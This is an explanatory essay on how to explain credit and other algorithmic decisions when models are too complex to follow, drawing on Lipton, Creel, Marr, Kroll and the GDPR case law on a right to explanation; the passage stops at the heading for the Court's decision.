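# Explaining Algorithmic Decisions to People When the Model Is Too Complex to Follow

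## When is an algorithm's decision too complex for a person to work through?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule to decide something about a person, or to help an official decide it, such as whether a bank lends to her, whether an employer interviews her, or which school place or benefit she receives. Some of these rules would fit on an index card, but others contain billions of numbers, and nobody can follow them from start to finish, including the engineers who built them. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such rules and their results in ways people can use.

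The *decision function* is the rule that turns data about a person into a score or a decision, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it. Each item of data, such as income or the number of missed payments, is a *feature*. A *score* is a single number, which the organisation compares with a *threshold*, the cut-off between approval and refusal. In *training*, software derives the rule from past cases by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs fit what happened, for instance which earlier borrowers repaid. Training usually stops before the model is put into use. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks, none of which let a model go on learning after deployment. Once training has stopped, the rule behind a given refusal is fixed, and somebody could in principle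 write it down and work through it.

Several kinds of people want an algorithm's decision explained. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and whether the data were right. The loan officer has to decide how far to rely on the score and what to tell the applicant. Auditors, including the bank's own model reviewers and public supervisors, care less about any one applicant than about how the rule treats everyone.

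Developers look for patterns that held in the training data but will fail in use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

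### A scorecard and one applicant

A lender might use a short scorecard. Every applicant starts at 300 points. The lender adds 0.05 points per euro of monthly income, subtracts 0.1 per euro of monthly debt payments, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and adds 10 for each year at the current address. An applicant needs 330 points to be approved. One applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 900 on her debts, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years.

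| Item | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 300 |
| Monthly income | 2,400 × 0.05 | +120 |
| Monthly debt payments | 900 × 0.1 | −90 |
| Missed payments | 1 × 40 | −40 |
| Years at current address | 2 × 10 | +20 |
| Total | | 310 |

She falls 20 points short, and the lender refuses her. The calculation takes nine steps: four multiplications, four additions or subtractions and a comparison with the threshold. She can redo it on paper and see how each factor affects her score. Another 100 euros of monthly income would add five points to any applicant's score, regardless of the rest of the file. Her missed payment took off 40 points, twice her shortfall.

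Real scorecards can be simple enough for a person to work through. SCHUFA, the main private credit bureau in Germany, holds data on about 68 million people and launched a new score in March 2026. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported at the launch that consumers could calculate it themselves. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up the points for twelve criteria. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a consumer guide, lists them. A clean payment record brings 264 points. A settled default brings 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two, but SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is still open. Time at the current address brings 0 to 94 points, with the full amount only after 20 years. The twelve maximums add up to 999, the highest possible score, so there is no room for an unlisted criterion that adds points.

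### From nine steps to two hundred billion

Lenders have reasons to want a more elaborate model than the example scorecard, which treats each feature separately and so cannot reflect that heavy debt payments matter less for someone with a high income. A decision tree can reflect this by using a branching list of yes-or-no questions (is income above 2,150 euros? are debt payments above 870?). The answers lead to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number. One tree makes a crude model, so developers often train a collection of hundreds, called an ensemble. Each tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their numbers.

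Tree-based models are common in banking. According to the European Central Bank's supervisory arm (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025), 10 of the 13 banks in its workshops used AI for credit scoring, and Singh and colleagues report that they mainly used decision-tree-based models for this. They warn against generalising from so small a sample, which the supervisors had picked from banks that already reported using AI.

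Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with 500 trees of depth 6, so that reaching a leaf in each tree takes at most six questions. To score the applicant by hand, a clerk answers up to 3,000 questions and then makes about 500 additions. At one step a second, this takes about 58 minutes, so a clerk could do the calculation and check it in a morning.

At the end, the clerk would have the total and know that it is below the threshold. The clerk would also have 500 small numbers, each of which depends on up to six conditions at once. Income may appear in hundreds of the questions, with a different cut-off each time, and its effect in any one tree depends on the other answers in that tree. If the applicant asks what another 100 euros a month would have done for her, the clerk has to go back through the trees with the new figure, and the result will hold for her file and perhaps for nobody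 else's. A person can therefore replicate the decision by hand, recomputing the model's output from its inputs step by step, without understanding it or being able to answer her question about the refusal. Whether someone could understand the ensemble without replicating it depends on the level at which it is described.

A language model's calculations are too long for a person even to replicate. These models, which are used in chatbots, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A lender might give one an applicant's file and have it draft a recommendation. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses for that token, since some models use only some of their parameters at a time. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At one operation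 a second, without stopping, a person would need over 6,000 years for a single token and more than a million years for a 200-token refusal letter.

The language model's decision is hard to work through because it takes so many steps. The ensemble's takes a manageable number, but hardly any of them means much by itself. Speed is not the obstacle in either case. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opaque computation partly as a process too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, and that anyone can look at it afterwards. She is right, because nobody finds the scorecard mysterious even though a computer finishes it in far less than a second.

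### What "transparent" can mean

Researchers were calling models "interpretable" without saying what they meant, so in 2016 Lipton split the idea of a transparent model into three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input data and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for example if they can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

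The scorecard is simulatable under any reading of "reasonable", but whether the ensemble is depends on the reading. Lipton concedes that the word is subjective but adds that human cognition is limited enough to confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. The ensemble takes 3,500 steps, about 400 times the scorecard's nine, and sensible people can differ over whether an hour of arithmetic is reasonable. The language model takes more than fifty million times as many steps as the ensemble to produce one token, which is too many under any reading.

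As Lipton also noticed, the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path through it, so a person might be able to follow one pass without understanding the whole model. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 questions and 64 leaves, but one applicant meets only six questions and one leaf. A model with 500 such trees has 31,500 questions, and the clerk who spends an hour on the applicant's score never sees nine tenths of them. Developers who want a tree that people can understand as a whole therefore keep it shallow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models that still sorts them by Lipton's three properties, limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

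Researchers who run experiments with people measure simulatability as how well a person can predict a model's output, with or without an explanation. From here on, "simulatability" has this meaning, and "replication by hand" refers to Lipton's.

Decomposability is separate from size. Every line of the scorecard has a plain meaning, but replacing income with an "index 17" computed from a dozen other figures would take that meaning away from its line. Even when a feature has a plain meaning, its weight can mislead. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk that, like the scorecard, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, because the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated. The ten points per year at an address could change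 in the same way. If they stand in for a steady job, they would shrink once the lender added job tenure to the card, though nothing about addresses had changed.

Some later writers rank the properties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This works if simulating a model includes being able to reason about it as a whole, as the survey requires, but it fails on Lipton's narrower wording. If the scorecard's four features were relabelled A, B, C and D, a schoolchild could still arrive at 310 without knowing what the number means.

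Algorithmic transparency does little for a refused applicant, but it matters to a developer who has to retrain a model on new data and wants to know the result will not be erratic. Linear models are weighted sums, like the scorecard, and mathematicians can prove that training them converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, which include language models.

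These distinctions show why whole families of models shouldn't be called readable or unreadable. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, and Lipton concludes that none of the supposedly simple families is inherently interpretable. People do no better by these standards, since nobody can step through what happens in a loan officer's brain. A loan officer can give a reason afterwards, but it may not match the process that led to the decision.

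### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Much of the research on explanation aims to produce something similar for machines, a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be readable. Developers can instead design an *inherently interpretable model*, such as a short scorecard, whose rule a person can read directly. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on how users deal with explanations, also distinguishes explanations by scope. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, and a *local explanation* covers one result. The lender's rules for adding and subtracting points are a global explanation of the scorecard, and the table with the applicant's own figures is a local one.

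For the scorecard, the local account is just the global rule with the applicant's numbers filled in. For the ensemble, it may be true that her missed payment weighed heavily but wrong to expect the same for the next applicant. Lipton gives an example with images, where a map of the pixels that mattered to a neural network's output may look very different after a single pixel changes.

Post-hoc explanation lets the lender keep its accurate model and add an explanation on top, but that explanation can be plausible and false. Lipton gives the example of university admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has been used to hide racial or gender discrimination. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please their readers may reproduce this practice on a large scale, deliberately or not.

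In credit scoring, a lender may lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a test on data from the loan platform Lending Club. The benchmark was an ensemble of trees made with XGBoost, a common software package. The researchers then built two kinds of readable model on only 10 features, 88.5% fewer than they had started with, and got comparable performance. One dataset cannot show that this always works, but the result puts the burden of proof on a lender who says that only a complicated model will do. The researchers also combined readable models with post-hoc explanation by using SHAP to help pick the 10 features. SHAP is a post-hoc method that gives each feature a number for its share in an output.

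### What disclosure can cure

Opacity has causes other than complexity. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced it to three sources. The first is secrecy, where companies and public bodies hide their rules to protect a business or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and form of learned models, which even skilled readers cannot follow. Creel, who is interested in what baffles experts, quotes Burrell's description of this third source as a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

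Disclosure removes secrecy, but it only partly overcomes a lack of skill. Published code helps people who can read it, but the refused applicant benefits only if a journalist or consumer group reads it for her, or if the lender explains the rule in ordinary words. Disclosure doesn't help when the problem is scale. If the lender sent her all 31,500 questions in its ensemble, she would have the complete rule and still not understand why she was refused. Insiders can be in the same position. Singh and colleagues report that a few of the 13 banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their AI models reached results, even though the banks had mostly developed the models in house and nobody was hiding the workings from them.

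The new SCHUFA score is a good test of disclosure because skill and scale are hardly obstacles to following it. The points are public, and the calculation only requires adding up twelve lines. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world, yet people complained that they could not understand it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases that came to its advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers wrote up the most striking cases, which show what kinds of problems exist but, as the federation says, not how common they are.

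Part of it is that the disclosure left some information secret. Some consumers had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" at the changeover with no change in their finances, and a table for the new score cannot explain a drop from the old one. The table also doesn't include any lender's threshold. Jäger notes that banks often apply their own criteria, such as income, and that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were to use the new score at first, with banks holding off until 2028. A person can therefore know her exact score without knowing whether it played any part in a refusal. vzbv lists this among the questions that lawmakers still have to settle.

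Other complaints concern things that anyone can look up. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. His score is easy to understand, since none of the twelve criteria measures wealth and several reward a history of borrowing. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" The table lists the points for length of time at an address but doesn't explain why an address should count. To explain that, SCHUFA would have to show how often people who have recently moved fail to pay their bills, compared with otherwise similar people who haven't moved.

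## What is the difference between explaining a model's structure and explaining every computation?

A *structural explanation* of an algorithm's decision describes which features affect the score, whether each one raises or lowers it, how they combine, and where the threshold lies. A *computational trace* records every operation the model carried out for one decision.

For the example scorecard, explaining the structure and explaining every computation are almost the same, because the nine steps that led to 310 points also show the rule. They differ much more for the ensemble of 500 trees, where the trace has about 3,500 entries but a structural explanation might fit in a paragraph. The Court of Justice of the European Union has made a similar distinction in data protection law, but scientists made it in the 1970s, when they asked what it takes to understand a brain or a large computer program.

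### The rule, the code and the run

Creel, who writes about scientific computing, distinguishes three things a person can know about a computer system. *Functional transparency* means knowing the rule the system follows. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the program's code carries out that rule. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

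A structural explanation describes the rule, so it is closest to what Creel calls functional transparency. Despite the similar name, her structural transparency concerns code. A computational trace belongs to her run transparency, which also includes knowing how people collected the data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Programmers can write the same rule in many languages, so an auditor may know that a lender's software adds up 500 numbers and compares the total with a threshold without knowing how the code does it. A developer may know how every neuron in a neural network works but be unable to state the rule the trained network follows.

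Hand-written code can also make its overall rule hard to see. Creel's example is the climate model, which scientists assemble from smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, they add "kludges", local repairs with no theoretical basis, which can change the overall rule in ways that nobody can state. The same could happen to a benefits system after decades of patches, even if it uses no machine learning.

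Creel's scheme draws on the same ideas from classical computing as the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) describes three levels at which people need to understand any machine that processes information. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits rules that shoppers already accept: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, two piles cost the same whether paid for together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions provably define addition. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, such as carrying a digit when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the procedure, which could be the register's wires or a child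 with a pencil.

Creel says that functional transparency resembles Marr's middle level and run transparency resembles the bottom one. *Vision* has no separate level for code. Marr's earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four levels, and the one at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms" is close to code.

Creel's scheme leaves out Marr's top level, the question of why this is the right thing to compute. That is a serious gap for decisions about people, since the consumer in Hesse who complained about the address points was asking this question. Marr answered it for the cash register with conditions that everyone accepts, but no such conditions determine how many points two years at an address deserve. A lender can appeal only to its goal of predicting who will repay and to its records of earlier borrowers.

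In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif discusses a related distinction between not knowing how a model works and not knowing what it represents. The SCHUFA table shows readers how the model works, but they can still be unsure whether the address points represent stability, age, home ownership or something else.

### One refusal, described four ways

Suppose the lender runs the applicant's file through the ensemble, which uses the same four features as the scorecard. The lender approves totals of zero or more, and hers is −0.31, so it refuses her. The lender could describe the refusal at any of four levels.

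| Level | What the lender could tell her | Question this helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The model predicts default, and address counts because people who had recently moved defaulted more often in the lender's records | Why should this count at all? |
| Rule | Debt payments and missed payments lower the score, income and time at an address raise it, debts matter more at low incomes, and the cut-off is zero | What counts against people like me? |
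| Code | One part of the program reads the file, another goes through the trees, and a third adds up the results | Was there a bug? |
| Run | The four values in her file, the version of the model, and all 3,500 steps | Was my data wrong? |

One tree's part of the trace might show that her income is above 2,150 euros, her debt payments are above 870, she has missed a payment, she has lived at her address for less than three years, her income is below 2,650, and her debt payments are below 1,040, so the model adds −0.004. The parts for the other 499 trees look much the same.

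She needs only the first few lines of the trace, which hold the four input values, to check whether her data were wrong. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name, she can spot the mistake without looking at any of the trees. A bug is harder for her to find, because an engineer has to compare the code with the rule it should carry out. The engineer might discover that the program treats a blank field as zero or reads a yearly income as a monthly one. A trace of a single run can't show what counts against people like her, because answering that requires other files as well as her own.

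### A complete record that explains nothing

Humphreys (2009) gives the most widely cited definition of opaque computation in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the parts of it that are relevant to what she is trying to know. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys thinks most scientific simulations are essentially opaque, because no person can examine and justify every element of the calculation.

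Whether a decision is clear to someone depends on which parts of the explanation are relevant to them. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds trivial. Greif adds that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, and that there is often no common standard for deciding what is relevant. The same refusal could therefore be clear to an applicant who only wants to check her data but opaque to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats everybody.

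But the definition is hard to apply to the clerk who works through the ensemble by hand. The clerk has seen every step, so it is hard to say which part is still unknown, yet the applicant's question about another 100 euros a month remains unanswered. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a complete record, "a mountain of computer tape", but nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts.

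In an earlier book, Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel objects that for a long program this could take more than a lifetime, and even a person who finished would not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result. If a program stops at once with an error message, anyone can trace the path it took, but doing so reveals almost nothing about the rest of the program.

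Some evidence suggests that users feel the same way. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for identifying fake reviews, reports that explanations faithful to a model's internals risk seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. It is equally critical of readable explanations that have little to do with what the model did.

### What a good explanation can leave out

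Scientists often leave things out of explanations, and they also include things they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its particles as though they never interacted, although real particles do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this example to argue that a simplified account of a model isn't bad just because parts of it are untrue. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion *idealisation*. The London Tube map is another example, since it straightens the lines but passengers can still use it to reach the right station.

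The gas law works because, at low pressure and high temperature, the interactions between particles barely affect the quantities in the equation. Physicists can check this by adding the interactions back term by term and seeing that each new term contributes less than the one before. At high pressure the interactions do matter, so physicists use another equation. The principle behind this practice, which Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is that a good idealisation keeps the *difference-makers*, the factors the outcome depends on, and distorts only the rest.

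A Dutch pollution model failed this test. In 2021 the national health institute, RIVM, built a model of how nitrogen spreads. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the shortcut. It had distorted something the answer depended on, although it was no more false than the gas law's assumption that particles don't interact.

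The lender's one-paragraph account of the ensemble leaves out 31,500 cut-offs. This is harmless if the cut-offs only fill in the pattern that the paragraph describes. But suppose the training data held few borrowers with incomes between 2,350 and 2,450 euros, and several of them happened to default. The trees could then give the applicant, who earns 2,400, a lower score than people who earn slightly less. The statement that income raises the score would be false for her, though true for nearly everybody else, and it would hide the fault she might want to complain about. Developers can prevent this by training the trees under a constraint that more income never lowers the score, so that the statement holds for every applicant.

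Without such a constraint, someone has to check the short account against the model, as physicists check the gas law. Sullivan cites tests of methods for ranking features in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining. Sullivan concludes that the leading explanation methods often fail as idealisations, although better ones are possible. Tekkesinoglu (2026) points out in *When Explanations Deceive* that technical limits and human biases can produce explanations that conceal important limitations, even when nobody means to mislead.

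### Describing how the rule arose

A gas is a convenient example of a system that can be explained briefly. Marr notes that physicists describe a bottle of gas by its temperature and pressure and don't write an equation for each particle. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that the comparison applies to brains. Temperature is a good summary because the atoms in a gas are all alike, can swap places and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of events going back to birth. The trees in the ensemble aren't interchangeable either, since each one corrects errors left by those before it.

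Lillicrap and Kording note that a researcher can write the code for a network that recognises objects in fewer than 100 lines, but the trained network has millions of parameters, also called *weights*. The researcher can inspect every weight and every operation, and so has a complete description of the network, but still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. People do understand the network's *architecture* (how the parts connect), its *objective* (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and its *learning rule* (how each error changes the weights). Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining networks in these terms, at least until somebody finds a better way to describe what happens after training.

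Reducing a complex model to rules a person can follow will probably be difficult because some tasks can't be captured in a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go. People have long written instructional books about it, but whatever small set of rules a player learns, the rules left out still contain a lot of information. Image recognition seems to be similar. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand even the smaller versions. Researchers have since learned to describe some of the computation inside large networks, including language models, but nobody has reduced one to a page of rules.

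Two sentences could describe how the lender built the ensemble. The lender trained 500 trees of depth 6 on its records of earlier loans to predict which borrowers would default within a year. Each new tree reduced the error that remained. This description is true and easy to understand, but every applicant would receive the same one, whether the lender approved or refused her. Another lender could follow the same procedure with different records and get a different rule.

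Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. A recipe describes the first, but an applicant wants to know about the second. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this. They divide the description of a network into compact principles and data that nobody can compress, and most of what a trained network contains comes from the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks used to study sight, raises a similar question about whether an explanation of vision will have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. More hopefully, it suggests that researchers may still find simpler descriptions of the trained networks.

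Lillicrap and Kording also use a standard of understanding that suits developers better than applicants. They value the recipe because it lets researchers build variants and predict the effect of changes. An applicant can't retrain the model, but parts of the recipe may still be worth telling her, such as whether "default" means one late instalment or three months without payment. And someone who knew how hospitals had treated the patients in the records could have predicted the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma without knowing any of its weights.

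### There may be no short rule

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considered the possibility that some problems have no compact theory. Marr calls a compact theory Type 1. A Type 2 theory covers a problem solved by many processes acting at once, whose interaction is "its own simplest description", and Marr suggests protein folding as a likely case. At any moment only a few of the forces on the folding chain matter, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that ignores most of the interactions will leave out something crucial. Neural networks now predict the shapes of most proteins well, but they are large learned models, so their success doesn't provide a compact theory of folding.

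If the ensemble is like this, a structural explanation will always be partly wrong, however carefully someone writes it. But it is hard to know whether the ensemble is like this. Marr warns that failing to find a short theory doesn't show that none exists, and adds that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two types.

The Lending Club test suggests that credit scoring is probably closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. But the test shows that a short rule can perform as well as the ensemble, not that the ensemble follows a short rule. Two equally accurate models can refuse different people. A lender that finds an equally good short rule would do better to make its decisions with that rule than to offer it as an explanation of the ensemble.

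### Understanding a system through its purpose and its tests

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) thinks that this discussion pays too much attention to machinery. Kroll argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use. People can understand a system through its design, by asking what its makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and why, and through its behaviour, by measuring its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards. When a company claims that nobody can understand its system, Kroll regards this as a choice by those in control and, in bad cases, as malpractice.

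Both methods can find things that a trace would miss. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. The correlation with income may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a reviewer who asked what the model was supposed to measure would reject the model. As an example of testing, Kroll cites a study by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that informs bail decisions in the United States. The study found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. An auditor could test the ensemble similarly by submitting thousands of invented files that differ only in the time at an address.

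Kroll is persuasive about responsibility. A lender can't avoid responsibility for its ensemble by saying it is too complicated, since the lender chose it and could have chosen a scorecard. This argument is strongest where readable models perform well, as they seem to in credit. It is weaker for image recognition, where insisting on a short rule may mean giving up the task.

The claim that systems can always be understood is less convincing for a single decision. An applicant learns nothing about her own file from knowing that the lender wanted to predict default. Tests cover only the files that somebody thought to try, so an auditor who raised income in steps of 500 euros could easily miss a dip between 2,350 and 2,450. Kroll concedes that some builders apply learning software to data without deciding what it should capture, that design records usually exist but the people who need them for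 a review generally can't get them, and that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's full mechanism.

Kroll argues that policy should not aim to explain each decision, because an individual right to explanation does little about group discrimination or the imbalance of power between a person and an institution. This may be correct, but it implies that auditors can understand the system and that the applicant's own question matters less, and an applicant could reasonably disagree.

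### When someone needs the trace

Even a perfect structural explanation will not reveal faults that lie outside the rule. Creel gives the example of balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the telescopes' data, changing a 0 to a 1, so the scientists use special circuits that detect and repair the damage. Neither the algorithm nor the code contains an error. If the lender's computer stored the applicant's debt payments of 900 euros as a whole number, one flipped bit could turn them into 2,948, more than she earns.

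Other faults lie in the code. Scientists working on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't known about. They noticed the errors because the results disagreed, which supports Kroll's faith in testing. But to make the results agree, they had to examine details such as how accurately each package computed its integrals. Testing can show that something has gone wrong, but an engineer often needs a record of the intermediate steps to find out where.

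A trace helps much less when the problem lies in what the data mean. Courts in the United States have used risk scores that count a defendant's earlier arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the arrest count can be accurate and the score still unfair. Creel includes this under run transparency because a person needs to know how the data were collected, but a list of operations would contain only the number of arrests. Faults in training data can be just as hard to see in a trace. Google researchers had a network generate pictures of what it classified as dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. Few of its training images had probably shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The researchers learned this from the pictures, and a printout of neuron activity would hardly have suggested it.

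The lender therefore has good reason to be able to produce a trace, even if it never sends one to an applicant. It needn't store all 3,500 steps. Kroll argues that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, so that rerunning a case gives the same result. For the ensemble, the lender would have to keep the input values, the score and the exact versions of the model and the software. An engineer could then regenerate the steps on request. If a cosmic ray had flipped a bit during the original calculation, the rerun would not repeat the error, but its score would differ from the one on file, and the engineer would know to look for a fault in the original run.

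## What does European data protection law require to be explained?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018 and limits what organisations may do with data about people. The organisation responsible for processing the data is called the *controller*, which for the refused applicant may be the lender or a credit agency. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR entitles her to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does, and that describing every step in the calculation would not count as an explanation.

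### The text of the regulation

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to give a person information about its use of her data. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from her, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets her ask a controller what data it holds about her and what it does with them. Under all three articles, the controller must tell her that automated decision-making exists and, "at least in those cases", give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

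Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

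That list doesn't include an explanation. Recital 71 lists one alongside the other three safeguards, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it describes. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, where legislators set out their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties by themselves.

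### Did the right exist?

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would effectively create a "right to explanation" for people subject to algorithmic decisions. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to relate the input features to the predictions, which is close to what a structural explanation does.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with a paper arguing that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, much like the distinction between global and local explanations. Only Recital 71 mentions explaining a decision after it has been made, and it isn't binding. The European Parliament had wanted the binding safeguards to include an explanation, but the final article left it out. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains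 data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can only require a general description. Article 15 uses the same words, so on this reading it requires no more.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought both sides had departed from the text. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 already provide a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not", and that the information provided must at least let a person exercise her other rights. If she has a right to contest a decision, information that doesn't help her contest it is hardly meaningful.

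A general description would be enough for the applicant if the lender used its scorecard, but not if it used the ensemble of 500 trees. A law that required only a general description would therefore not give her enough information about the ensemble's decision, which is where she most needs an explanation.

Data protection authorities took a middle position in guidelines revised in February 2018. They wanted controllers to find simple ways of telling people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but not necessarily to disclose the full algorithm. The guidelines weren't binding on courts, so the dispute remained unresolved.

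### Who owes the explanation when an agency calculates the score?

Lenders often buy scores from a credit agency, such as SCHUFA in Germany. If a person asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it could reply that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the number. If both replies were legally valid, nobody would owe her an explanation.

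The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case that a person brought after a lender refused them a loan. It ruled that an agency that automatically calculates the probability that someone will pay is itself making an automated decision under Article 22, provided that another company "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This summary of the ruling comes from Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled in the later case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

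The SCHUFA judgment established that the agency may have to answer her request, but it left open what the answer should contain.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a new or extended contract for 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which she couldn't afford the contract. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

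The agency appealed, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, which didn't let her understand how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply, the city replied that the agency had already done enough.

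CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. The judges noticed that the information she had received indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had refused her because the agency rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The agency appeared to have explained a different score from the one it had used.

The court appointed an expert to help it decide exactly what to order. The expert drew up a minimum list, which the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reproduces. For the applicant with the scorecard, the list would look like this.

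| What the expert asked for | What the lender would have to send |
|---|---|
| The personal data used to form each factor | Income of 2,400 euros, debt payments of 900, one missed payment, two years at her address |
| The mathematical formula | 300 + 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt payments − 40 × missed payments + 10 × years at address |
| The value she received for each factor | +120, −90, −40 and +20 |
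| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | None on this scorecard. In the SCHUFA score, an example would be the 135 points for a default settled between one and two years ago |
| Other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after | A list of other applicants' results |

The last item was meant to let CK check the rest. If the agency sent her a false formula, she might never notice from her own file, but that formula would be unlikely to reproduce many other people's scores. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, with the names left in. The expert also thought CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and knew how the agency valued each item in it.

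This was a demand for replication by hand. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR really went that far.

### What the Court decided

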